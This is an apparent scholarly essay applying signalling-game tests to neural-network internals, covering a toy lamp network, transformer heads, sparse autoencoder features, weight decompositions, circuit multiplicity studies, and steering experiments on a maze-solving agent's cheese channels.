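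Some philosophers compare how much information a signal carries about states and about acts, instead of requiring perfect information. Klein and Martínez (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply the signalling framework to signals inside an organism, which they think it should fit as well as signals between organisms. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) summarises a model of this kind, in which the sender might be a nerve cell that responds to damage in a nail. The receiver is the motor cortex, which can give protecting the nail a high, medium, low or null priority. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the states are equally likely, the messages have more mutual information with the acts than with the states, so they count as predominantly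 imperative.

In the lamp network, m carries one bit about u. It also carries one bit about the pair (w, d), because the readings determine m, though m leaves another bit about them undetermined. It carries one bit about the relay's output and none about the switch. Comparing these amounts therefore gives a tie with the narrow receiver and makes m descriptive with the wide one, whether the sender is narrow or wide. Zollman's test and this comparison give the same result for m only when the sender is narrow.

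If the listed states determine a signal, it carries as many bits about them as it has in total, so it can't carry more about anything else. A signal can therefore be predominantly imperative only if the listed states leave it partly undetermined, as they must in the pain model. The same would happen in the lamp network if we listed only w as the state. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) describes Skyrms's measure of the information in a signal as the logarithm of the factor by which the signal changes a probability. For w alone that is log₂(½ / ½) = 0, so m would carry no bits about the state and one about the relay's output. Someone who cared about one sensor and treated the other as interference would therefore call the signal imperative, while someone who cared about both would call it a tie.

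### Complete layers

We can call the state of a layer complete if everything after it, taken as the receiver, depends on the input only through that state. In a transformer, the residual stream at all positions between two layers is complete. L4H11's vector is not, because later components also read the rest of the stream. Even the whole stream vector at one position usually isn't complete, because later heads can read information from other positions.

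In a network without randomness, the input x fixes a layer's complete state, L = f(x), which in turn fixes the output, y = g(L). Given L, the output has probability 1, so no complete layer is purely descriptive by Zollman's test. The layer is directive if two possible inputs produce the same L, and has no label if every input produces a different L. Choosing a narrower receiver doesn't make the layer descriptive, since L also fixes what every later component does. Widening the sender to include earlier layers can only turn an unlabelled layer into a directive one, because a layer that identifies the input also identifies every complete state between the input and itself, but a layer that identifies one of those states may not identify the input.

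In the lamp network, the complete state at the depth of the signal is the pair (m, c). It is directive because it fixes the switch position but is compatible with two of the eight possible inputs. With the same wide sender and receiver, m alone gets no label. The boundary is the same in both cases, so this difference comes from changing the signal.

By the data-processing inequality, if X affects Z only through Y, then Z can't carry more information about X than Y does. So information about the input can't increase from one complete layer to the next. The lamp network's input has three bits, (m, c) carries two of them, and the switch position carries one. Each of these states carries exactly one bit about the switch position.

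Comparing how much a signal conveys about the input and the output leads to the opposite conclusion from Zollman's test. Without randomness, a complete layer always carries at least as many bits about the input as about the output, so by this comparison it can be mainly descriptive or tied but never mainly imperative. By Zollman's test, it can be directive or unlabelled but never descriptive. For example, the pair (m, c) carries two bits about the input and one about the act, so it is mainly descriptive by the comparison but directive by Zollman's test. The results differ because Zollman's test depends on what the signal leaves open, while the comparison depends on how much it conveys. Neither seems a safe way to classify a complete layer.

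This problem also arises in trained networks. Researchers can treat the sender and receiver of a signalling game as a single network, as *ELCC* notes, and train it as an autoencoder with a discrete bottleneck. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and a discrete bottleneck passes only one of a limited set of messages. If the receiver gets only the message, the message fixes its output. The message then can't count as purely descriptive under Zollman's test, even though the receiver's whole task is to recover what the sender observed. If the receiver must instead pick out the sender's item from several that it sees itself, the message alone no longer fixes the output, so it could count as purely descriptive.

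In a language model, whether a layer counts as descriptive or directive depends largely on where we place the output. A complete layer fixes the scores for the next token. If the model then draws a token at random according to those scores, and we count the draw as part of the receiver, the layer usually doesn't determine which token is chosen. A layer that preserved the whole input would then be purely descriptive. Layers can also preserve differences between inputs that are too small to affect anything later. Such differences could make a layer's information about the input perfect, and the layer would then lose its directive label even though no component uses them.

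### Holding the other inputs fixed

A defender of a fixed label could reply that m does determine the switch position once we know the wiring. m alone carries no information about a (I(m; a) = 0), but given c it carries one bit (I(m; a | c) = 1). Similarly, m alone carries no information about w, but given d it carries one bit. If we always hold the other inputs fixed, m carries perfect information about the state and the act in all four cuts, so the boundary no longer matters.

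This reply would also erase the published contrast between Zollman's two equilibria. In the a-equilibrium, the message and the receiver's identity together fix the act, and in the d-equilibrium they together fix the state. Counting only one receiver holds that identity fixed. The reply would also erase the contrast in Chen's game, where a message leaves the act open only because z varies, as c does here. In general, a signal and everything else a deterministic receiver uses together fix its act. If we hold everything else constant, we are no longer asking whether the signal settles the act, but whether it makes any difference to the act, and every signal a receiver uses does.

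A more moderate rule would hold fixed only what stays constant in normal use. If electricians always wired the switch the same way, we could reasonably ignore c and call m an instruction. But in the example the wiring varies as often as the sensors do, and the network has a component for dealing with it. To apply this rule to a trained network, we would need to know the range of inputs the network normally gets.

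The example doesn't depend on the relay copying m, since any component whose output depends on m alone would give the same results in its place. If copying did disqualify the relay as a receiver, it would also disqualify the transmitter as a sender, because the transmitter only copies u. That would leave only the wide sender and wide receiver. Zollman's test gives no label for that pair, so m would have no label rather than a constant one.

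### What keeps a signal in use

So far we have labelled the signal by the probabilities of states and acts, regardless of whether it was useful. If we reverse the controller's output so that the lamp lights only when the sensors agree, the network fails every time, but every number in the table stays the same. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) accept that signals have this kind of informational content, but they also define functional content, which depends on what stabilises the use of the signal. A signal has functional content only if selection or learning maintains an equilibrium and the receiver responds to that signal differently from at least one other.

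When sender and receiver have the same payoffs, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the baseline, which is the average payoff of the best strategy that ignores all signals.
2. For each state in which the signal occurs, find how far the payoff exceeds the baseline, and count any state that doesn't exceed it as 0.
3. Multiply each amount by the probability of that state given the signal, and scale the results to add up to 1.

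One of their cases has three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender sends M₁ in S₁ and S₂, and the receiver's response yields a payoff of 7 in S₁ and 4 in S₂. A receiver that ignored the signals could average 4 by always performing the act that suits S₃. Since the response to M₁ does no better than that average in S₂, the functional content of M₁ is S₁ alone, although its informational content is "S₁ or S₂".

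Functional content can also be false, which is an advantage when identifying descriptions. By Zollman's test, a descriptive signal occurs in only one state, so it is never sent in the wrong one. Shea and colleagues discuss a mating signal that high-quality males always send and low-quality males sometimes send. Females accept it half the time. Both sides get a payoff above the baseline only when the male is of high quality, so the signal's functional content is that the male is of high quality. This content is false when a low-quality male sends the signal.

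In the lamp network, the payoff is 1 when the lamp is right and 0 when it is wrong. Without the signal the lamp is right half the time, so the baseline is ½. With the narrow receiver, the content of m = 1 is (0, 1) over u = 0 and u = 1 if the sender is narrow, and (0, ½, ½, 0) over the readings (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) if the sender is wide. In both cases the content is that the sensors disagree. If the transmitter made an error one time in ten, m = 1 would keep this content but sometimes be false, and it would no longer count as descriptive by Zollman's test under any cut.

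The published formula can't be applied unchanged to the wide receiver, because it is meant for receivers that see only the signal and it averages their acts separately from other circumstances. Here m = 1 leads to the switch being up as often as down, and so does m = 0, so the formula treats the two responses as identical and gives no functional content. But the network's success depends on the switch matching the wiring, and the separate averaging loses that match. If we use the payoff the network really gets in each state, the content is again that the sensors disagree, and m describes the same thing under all four cuts.

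Shea and colleagues define functional content only for states of the world, so their definition doesn't settle whether m also directs. We could extend their idea by asking which effects of m keep it in use. In this network, that effect would be lighting the lamp, whichever cut we choose, because the payoff belongs to the whole network and not to the relay or the controller. m would then both describe and direct under every cut. Where we draw the boundary around the whole network would still matter. If the lamp were there only to make a guard check the sensors, and we included the guard in the system, m would direct the guard's check as well as the lamp.

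## In what ways can a trained network be divided, and do the methods agree?

We built the lamp network with four components. Engineers also choose a trained network's layers, attention heads and neurons before training, but what the network learns need not correspond to these parts. Researchers have therefore looked for other parts in its activations, weights and connections. Each way of dividing the network gives a different list of possible senders, signals and receivers.

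| Division | How researchers obtain it | What the signal would be | What would read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | From the architecture | The residual stream at all positions between two layers | Everything in the later layers |
| Attention heads | From the architecture | The vector that one head adds to the stream | Later components whose weights respond to that vector |
| Neurons | From the architecture | One neuron's activation, written into the stream along a fixed direction | Later components whose weights respond to that direction |
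| Sparse features | By training a second network to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time | The strength of one learned direction | Later components whose weights respond to that direction |
| Task circuits | By removing connections and keeping those that a task needs | Whatever passes along one of the remaining connections | The component at the end of that connection |
| Weight components | By splitting the weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals | The activation that one piece produces | Other pieces that respond to that activation |
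| Clusters | By grouping units that have strong connections to one another | Everything that passes from one group to another | The group on the other side |

Some of these divisions fit inside one another, as heads fit inside layers, but others overlap only partly. Several heads can write the same sparse feature, one weight component can run through several heads, and a circuit can keep some of a head's connections and drop the rest. Two methods can therefore differ in which pieces of the network they group together, as well as in how large the parts are.

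### Features learned from activations

The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely correspond to recognisable properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a more useful set of directions. It approximates an activation vector h as

h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is a learned direction and f_i is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so most of the strengths are 0 on any given input. A transcoder works in a similar way but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The signal would be f_i d_i, and its readers would be the later components that respond to d_i.

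The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many researchers allow it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some added information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, while others could replace features it already had. They also trained another autoencoder on the feature directions and found that many features break down into combinations of other features. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. So the smaller set was incomplete, and the features in the larger set were not basic units.

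In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found something similar with transcoders. As they raised the number of available features from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number in use rose almost in proportion. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one broad feature. In the extreme case, a transcoder could give every training example its own feature.

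The number of features therefore affects what the signals are. For a text about Einstein, one autoencoder might give a single signal that is true only if the text concerns Einstein, and another might give three signals with weaker truth conditions. The network's computation is the same in both cases, because the autoencoder is not part of the network. To choose between these readings, we would need evidence about whether later components respond to the combination as a unit or to its parts separately.

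### Components found in the weights

A mechanism can also be spread over many neurons and several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered through the model. They expect a single direction in parameter space (where each point is a vector of all the network's weights) to correspond to this fact. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs that require the fact, but removing that part of the weights should make no difference on other inputs.

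Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for such directions. Let θ* be the vector of all the weights. APD starts with a set of component vectors P₁ to P_C, each as long as θ*, and trains them as follows:

1. **Faithfulness.** The components should add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ* and ΣP_c.
2. **Minimality.** For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds up the k components with the highest estimates and runs the network with only those weights. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
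3. **Simplicity.** The active components should have matrices of low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can read or write. Rank changes in jumps, so APD penalises a smooth substitute, the sum of the matrices' singular values raised to a power between 0 and 1.

Each loss rules out a solution that the other two would allow. Without the simplicity loss, the whole network could be a single component, which would be perfectly faithful and the only one needed for each input. Without the minimality loss, APD could cut the weights into tiny fragments that are simple and faithful but all needed for every input. Without the faithfulness loss, the components could produce the right outputs through a different computation than the network uses.

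These aims also conflict, so researchers have to choose how much weight to give each one, and the resulting parts depend partly on that choice. In three toy models with known mechanisms, APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. One of these settings is k, the number of components that each input needs, which researchers had to guess.

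Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the whole-network components with subcomponents. Each belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one, so it reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction. Instead of guessing k, they trained a function to predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, from g = 0 (the network can do without it) to g = 1 (it can't). During training they multiply each subcomponent by

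m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays in full, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength. The output has to stay the same for all these random combinations, and a further loss pushes every g towards 0. *Local loss landscape decomposition*, another alternative to APD, reconstructs gradients on individual examples instead of the weights, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

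The 2026 method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues keeps the random combinations but adds adversarial ones. It searches for the combination of strengths that damages the output most when applied to the subcomponents it treats as unimportant, and trains the decomposition to withstand that combination. It also penalises subcomponents that matter on many inputs, to stop one subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs. Some subcomponents still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

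They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token position. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 on a stricter count. One reason is that the decomposition must withstand random and adversarial combinations of subcomponents. If the method split one mechanism into many overlapping pieces and marked only one as important, switching the others back on would make the output too large.

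This is better evidence for real units than the transcoders provide, although a constant number of subcomponents doesn't guarantee that two runs would find the same ones. The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12 per cent of its training compute. The output changes moderately after 20 steps of adversarial search and drastically after 160, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

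Their results for attention are directly relevant to L4H11. Their model also has a head that puts most of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the same layer attend to that token too. The researchers traced this behaviour to one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights, each spanning several heads. Removing the pair's contribution removed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had it. So in this model, a pair of subcomponents shared across heads is responsible for attending to the previous token, rather than a single head. L4H11 is in a different model and may work differently, but we can't assume that the narrowest sender is a single head.

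This division also raises a problem about direction. Leaving aside the adjustment for distance between tokens, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ (x_t · V_Q)(U_Q · U_K)(V_K · x_s)

Here x_t and x_s are the stream vectors at the current and earlier positions, the V vectors are the directions the subcomponents read, and the U vectors are the directions they write. The equation takes the product of the two outputs, and neither subcomponent comes before the other. Because the equation is symmetrical, we could equally treat the key's output as a signal and the query subcomponent as part of its reader, or the reverse.

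### Clusters of strongly connected units

Graph clustering starts from the connections. Researchers treat neurons or other components as points, use the size of the weights as connection strengths, and look for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. A common measure is the normalised cut:

Ncut = Σ cut(X_i) / vol(X_i)

For each group X_i, cut(X_i) is the total strength of its connections to other groups, and vol(X_i) is the total connection strength of its members, counting internal connections twice. A lower score means a more modular network.

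For example, four units, A, B, C and D, might form a chain with connection strengths of 4 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 4 between C and D. If the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, each has a cut of 1 and a volume of 9, so the score is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If they are {A, C} and {B, D}, every connection runs between the groups and the score is 2, the worst possible for two groups. The better grouping puts the boundary between B and C, where the connection is weakest.

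Filan, Casper and colleagues used this approach in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They found that trained networks usually divide into clusters more cleanly than randomly initialised ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. This suggests that training produces some modular structure. But a lot of information may still pass between the clusters, and the result doesn't show that each cluster has a recognisable job.

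Clustering by raw weights also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose B is a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into 0. We can divide everything coming into B by 4 and multiply everything going out by 4 without changing what the network computes. The strengths in the chain are then 1, 4 and 4, and the score for {A, B} and {C, D} rises from 0.22 to 1. We learn little about how the network communicates from a boundary that depends on this choice. In scoring GPT-2 small, Wang avoids the simplest version of the problem by dividing by the overall size of each matrix. Causal evidence also supports Wang's group of thirty heads, because freezing them nearly abolished copying.

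### How many circuits does a task have?

Circuit discovery starts with a task rather than the whole network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. Each connection links a writing component to a reading component, so each could serve as a narrow sender–receiver boundary. A circuit includes only some of these connections, which determines which components count as readers of each writer.

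In very small networks, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the operation that the comparer performs in the lamp network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of its neurons, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit.

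They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could implement their intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if intervening on the neurons had the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

A single neuron can show how a circuit gets several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count 1 and 2 as high, the neuron computes OR, and a high value means that at least one input is 1. If we count only 2 as high, it computes AND, and a high value means that both inputs are 1. The sender is the same in both cases, so to choose between them we would have to check which difference in activation the next layer responds to, and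 it might respond to both.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These results call for some caution because XOR has only four input combinations, so an interpretation has very few cases to fit. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that the ambiguity isn't limited to logic gates.

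In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their main task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna" and not "Tom". They found one circuit, then searched for another with an added penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Each circuit had to perform the task with every other connection set to zero.

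The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of their combined total. As the researchers collected 20 such circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task.

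The intact network may not have two independent routes to the answer. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Perhaps both circuits need the 96 connections they share, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. So even if a circuit works in isolation, the network may not normally use it by itself.

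In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of neurons instead of connections. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and measured the effect of intervening on each of their 4,096 possible subsets. Some questions took two steps. For example, to answer who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar), one first has to identify the main character (Simba). Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those the same model produced when answering only the first step.

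In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this intervention made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while the same intervention on random neurons never did. Changing a few neurons was often enough. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz noticed this pattern after seeing the data. When the preference is slight, different sets of neurons can each change the answer without necessarily carrying the same information.

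Another of Yavuz's experiments gives a reason not to treat every influential state as a signal. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. But replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. On these questions, the neurons are like Lewis's sender that always sends m₁. Later components depend on their activations but get almost no information from them about which city the question concerns.

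### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. They used a copying task similar to the Harry Potter example. The model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten more words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

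The circuits were found with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections and removes the dispensable ones. For each connection, it gives the reading component the value that the writing component produced on a corrupted text, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, ACDC drops the connection. On average, two circuits from the same model shared between 37 and 79 per cent of their combined connections, depending on the model and on whether the circuits came from the same band. The overlap was slightly higher for circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

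Four further results count against that conclusion, at least for the four larger models:

- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- When the researchers added connections found in only one band to the common core, accuracy on the other bands improved by 93 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on the band they came from.
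- When they replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a text in another band, the output followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time.
- In a made-up task where models did use different components for two rules, the same methods detected the difference.

Transfer between bands wasn't perfect. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, while circuits from common words were 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits having more connections. The replacement experiment can't distinguish between mechanisms if the stream at the chosen layer already contains the word to be predicted, because the output will then follow the replacement whichever mechanism put the word there.

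Mahale reaches the opposite conclusion from a different design. The study uses one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect object identification, and varies how an analyst looks for the circuit. The seven choices are:

- the objective that the search optimises
- the way of disabling connections
- the way of corrupting the text
- the measure of success
- the threshold for size
- the wording of the prompts
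- the random seed

Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations that Mahale ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

Mahale then turned each circuit into a short standard statement about the model, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common to a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections. Fixing any one of the seven choices reduced disagreement only a little. Fixing the measure of success reduced it most, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed.

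Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits have 10 connections and more than a quarter have 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can share at most 0.1 per cent of their combined connections, and such pairs make up 18 per cent of the total. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27.5 per cent of pairs for the same model and task still disagreed, down from 73.2 per cent across all sizes. The rate for random circuits is higher.

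Mahale replies directly to the claim that such circuits are functionally interchangeable. Two circuits agreed about 60 per cent of the time on whether an example came out right, but this was almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. The measure for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Mahale found 0.015 overall and no more than 0.047 at any size, and concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

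A low kappa is only weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms. If two circuits are each right on 95 per cent of examples and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, of examples, but kappa will be 0. The most accurate circuits in Mahale's study are close to this, with 95 per cent accuracy and 92 per cent agreement. They could share a mechanism and differ only in connections that occasionally cause errors, though we might then expect some examples to be hard for both. The smallest circuits are right only about 51 per cent of the time. If the choice is between two names, that is no better than guessing, so these circuits are not alternative ways of doing the task.

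The same calculation weakens one piece of evidence for a common mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agree on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. These circuits average 88 to 96 per cent accuracy, so they would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were independent. The two studies may therefore not disagree on this measure. The case for a common mechanism must depend on the shared core and the transfer of connections between bands, which Mahale's results don't directly challenge.

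The studies also compare different kinds of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues use a single method, and their circuits share a core that accounts for most of their performance. Mahale varies the method, and Chen and colleagues deliberately look for circuits that differ. In both of these studies, the circuits have little in common. One method may keep finding much the same mechanism while different methods find different ones. The tasks may also explain the difference, if copying has a single main mechanism and indirect object identification does not. To separate these explanations, researchers could take two accurate circuits with almost no connections in common and test whether the states in one can replace the corresponding states in the other.

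For copying, one sender–receiver description may cover all the circuits. The connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, which correspond to the link between L4H11 and its readers, were mostly in the common core. In one of the Pythia models, every head classed as an induction head was in that core. The connections that varied between extractions more often involved heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. So the narrow boundary between previous-token heads and induction heads seems fairly stable for this task. The evidence is weaker on how many later components the receiver should include.

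When circuits are not interchangeable, there may be no single description. One circuit may keep a connection from a head to a particular reader while another drops it, so the head's vector would have that reader in one account but not the other. Whether a study can detect this depends on how it tests a circuit. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected, which in effect selects senders without specifying their readers. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can greatly exaggerate a circuit's accuracy. In their largest model, the core common to all five conditions was 85 percentage points more accurate when tested this way than when only its selected connections were kept.

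Two circuits that always give the same output might still need different interpretations. Like Zollman's two equilibria, they could produce the same acts in the same states and differ only in their code. Tests that compare only outputs would count them as interchangeable, although by Zollman's criteria the signals in one would be descriptions and those in the other instructions.

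## Do signals in game-playing networks say where things are or where to go?

In a game, a description is about where things are on the board, and an instruction is about where the agent should move. Researchers have studied two game-playing networks closely enough for us to apply the tests to their signals. One network looks for cheese in a maze, and the other solves Sokoban puzzles. In both, researchers could change the agent's route by editing a few activations.

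### The cheese channels

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. At each step the network receives an image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the game. Training lasted 200 million steps over 100,000 mazes, and the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

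In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. In about 5,000 of their mazes, the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In others it headed for the corner where the cheese used to be, and sometimes it reached neither. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese.

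The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its activations roughly keep the image's layout. About halfway through the network, they form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of values. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, positive values appear at the grid position that corresponds to the cheese's location.

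They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with a much smaller edit, setting just one of the 32,768 values at that depth, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect for every square, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are averages per move, not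 arrival rates. If each of ten moves had a probability of 0.647, the agent would take the whole direct route only 1.3 per cent of the time. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from its usual path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

### Three receivers for one signal

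Suppose the signal is the pattern in the 11 channels, and the sender is everything from the image up to that depth. For simplicity, suppose also that the pattern identifies the cheese's position exactly. We can then change only the receiver.

If the receiver is the next layer, its act is the set of activations it produces. These also depend on the other 117 channels, which carry whatever information the network has about the walls and the agent. The cheese pattern therefore determines the state but not the act, and Zollman's and Chen's tests both classify it as "the cheese is there". If we count only what the cheese channels themselves contribute to the next layer, the pattern determines the act as well, and Zollman's test doesn't classify it. No test classifies it as "go there", because the next layer's act is to produce activations, not to move the agent.

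A wider receiver includes all the later layers at every step, and its act is the agent's whole route. The same cheese position requires different routes in different mazes, so Zollman's and Chen's tests still give "the cheese is there", but Ward's condition for goal content now gives "go there". Mini and colleagues applied the same edit at every step, and the agent turned as the walls required and often ended up in the same region. Moving the edited value to another point on the grid also changed the destination, so the signal's contribution is specific.

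If the receiver is the action output alone, the act is a single move. The output doesn't read the cheese channels directly, so we have to treat the layers in between as a kind of transmission line. The move still depends on where the agent is standing, and Zollman's test still classifies the cheese signal as a description. Chen's test doesn't apply well, since the layers that use information about the walls are no longer part of the receiver. The activations in the last layer are an instruction, since they fix the probabilities of the moves and are compatible with many different mazes, but they are a different signal from the cheese channels.

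Under Millikan's test, the pattern describes the cheese's position for every receiver here, because each receiver's response depends on the cheese being there. The receivers differ in what their responses should produce, which is a set of activations for one, a journey for another, and a single step for a third.

| Receiver | Act | Tests that give "the cheese is there" | Tests that give "go there" |
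|---|---|---|---|
| Next layer | The layer's activations | Zollman, Chen, Millikan | None |
| All later layers, throughout the journey | The route | Zollman, Chen, Millikan | Millikan, Ward |
| Action output, at one step | A single move | Zollman, Millikan | Millikan, but only as "take a step towards it" |

Shea's test doesn't need a receiver, and it gives the signal both contents, where the cheese is and where to go. The network earns its reward because the cheese is at the marked position and because the signal gets the agent there. But during training the reward only ever depended on cheese in 25 squares, which is a problem for any test based on training history. To say that the pattern describes cheese at the bottom left, we have to assume that the rule linking grid positions to maze positions extends beyond the squares where training established it.

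### Belief, goal and the same movement

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but successfully redirecting the agent does not prove that they are. An agent would go to square x if it wanted cheese and wrongly believed the cheese was there, or if it knew where the cheese was but had acquired the goal of getting to x.

We can make this more precise. Suppose an agent values each square s by

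V(s) = p(s)·u + g(s)

where p(s) is the probability it gives to the cheese being at s, u is how much it values cheese, and g(s) is how much it values being at s whatever is there. If u is 10, raising p(x) from 0 to 0.8 adds 8 to the value of x. Raising g(x) from 0 to 8 adds the same amount. If nothing else changes, the two edits produce the same values and so the same movements, from every starting point and in every maze. More redirection experiments of the same kind wouldn't help, however often they succeeded. The network may not calculate anything like V, but the argument only needs the two readings to predict the same movements.

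*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a parallel case in a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robot had to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers could redirect its reach to the other object by editing the activations at the noun in the instruction, at the image of the scene, or at the point where the model reads out its action. They interpret these edits as changing, respectively, what the robot is looking for, where it perceives each object, and the target position. The reach changed in the same way each time, so these interpretations have to rest on where in the model each edit was made and what else it affects. For example, when the researchers moved the objects around, the robot with the edit at the noun still went for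 the substituted object in all 60 trials. This is evidence that the edit changes which object the robot seeks and doesn't just mark a place.

Some of the maze results also show more than redirection. Mini and colleagues recorded the difference between the activations at this depth with and without cheese in the maze, and called it the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If it controlled how much the agent wanted cheese in general (u in the formula), it should have worked wherever the cheese was. The remaining possibilities are that it encodes a belief about a place or a goal of reaching that place.

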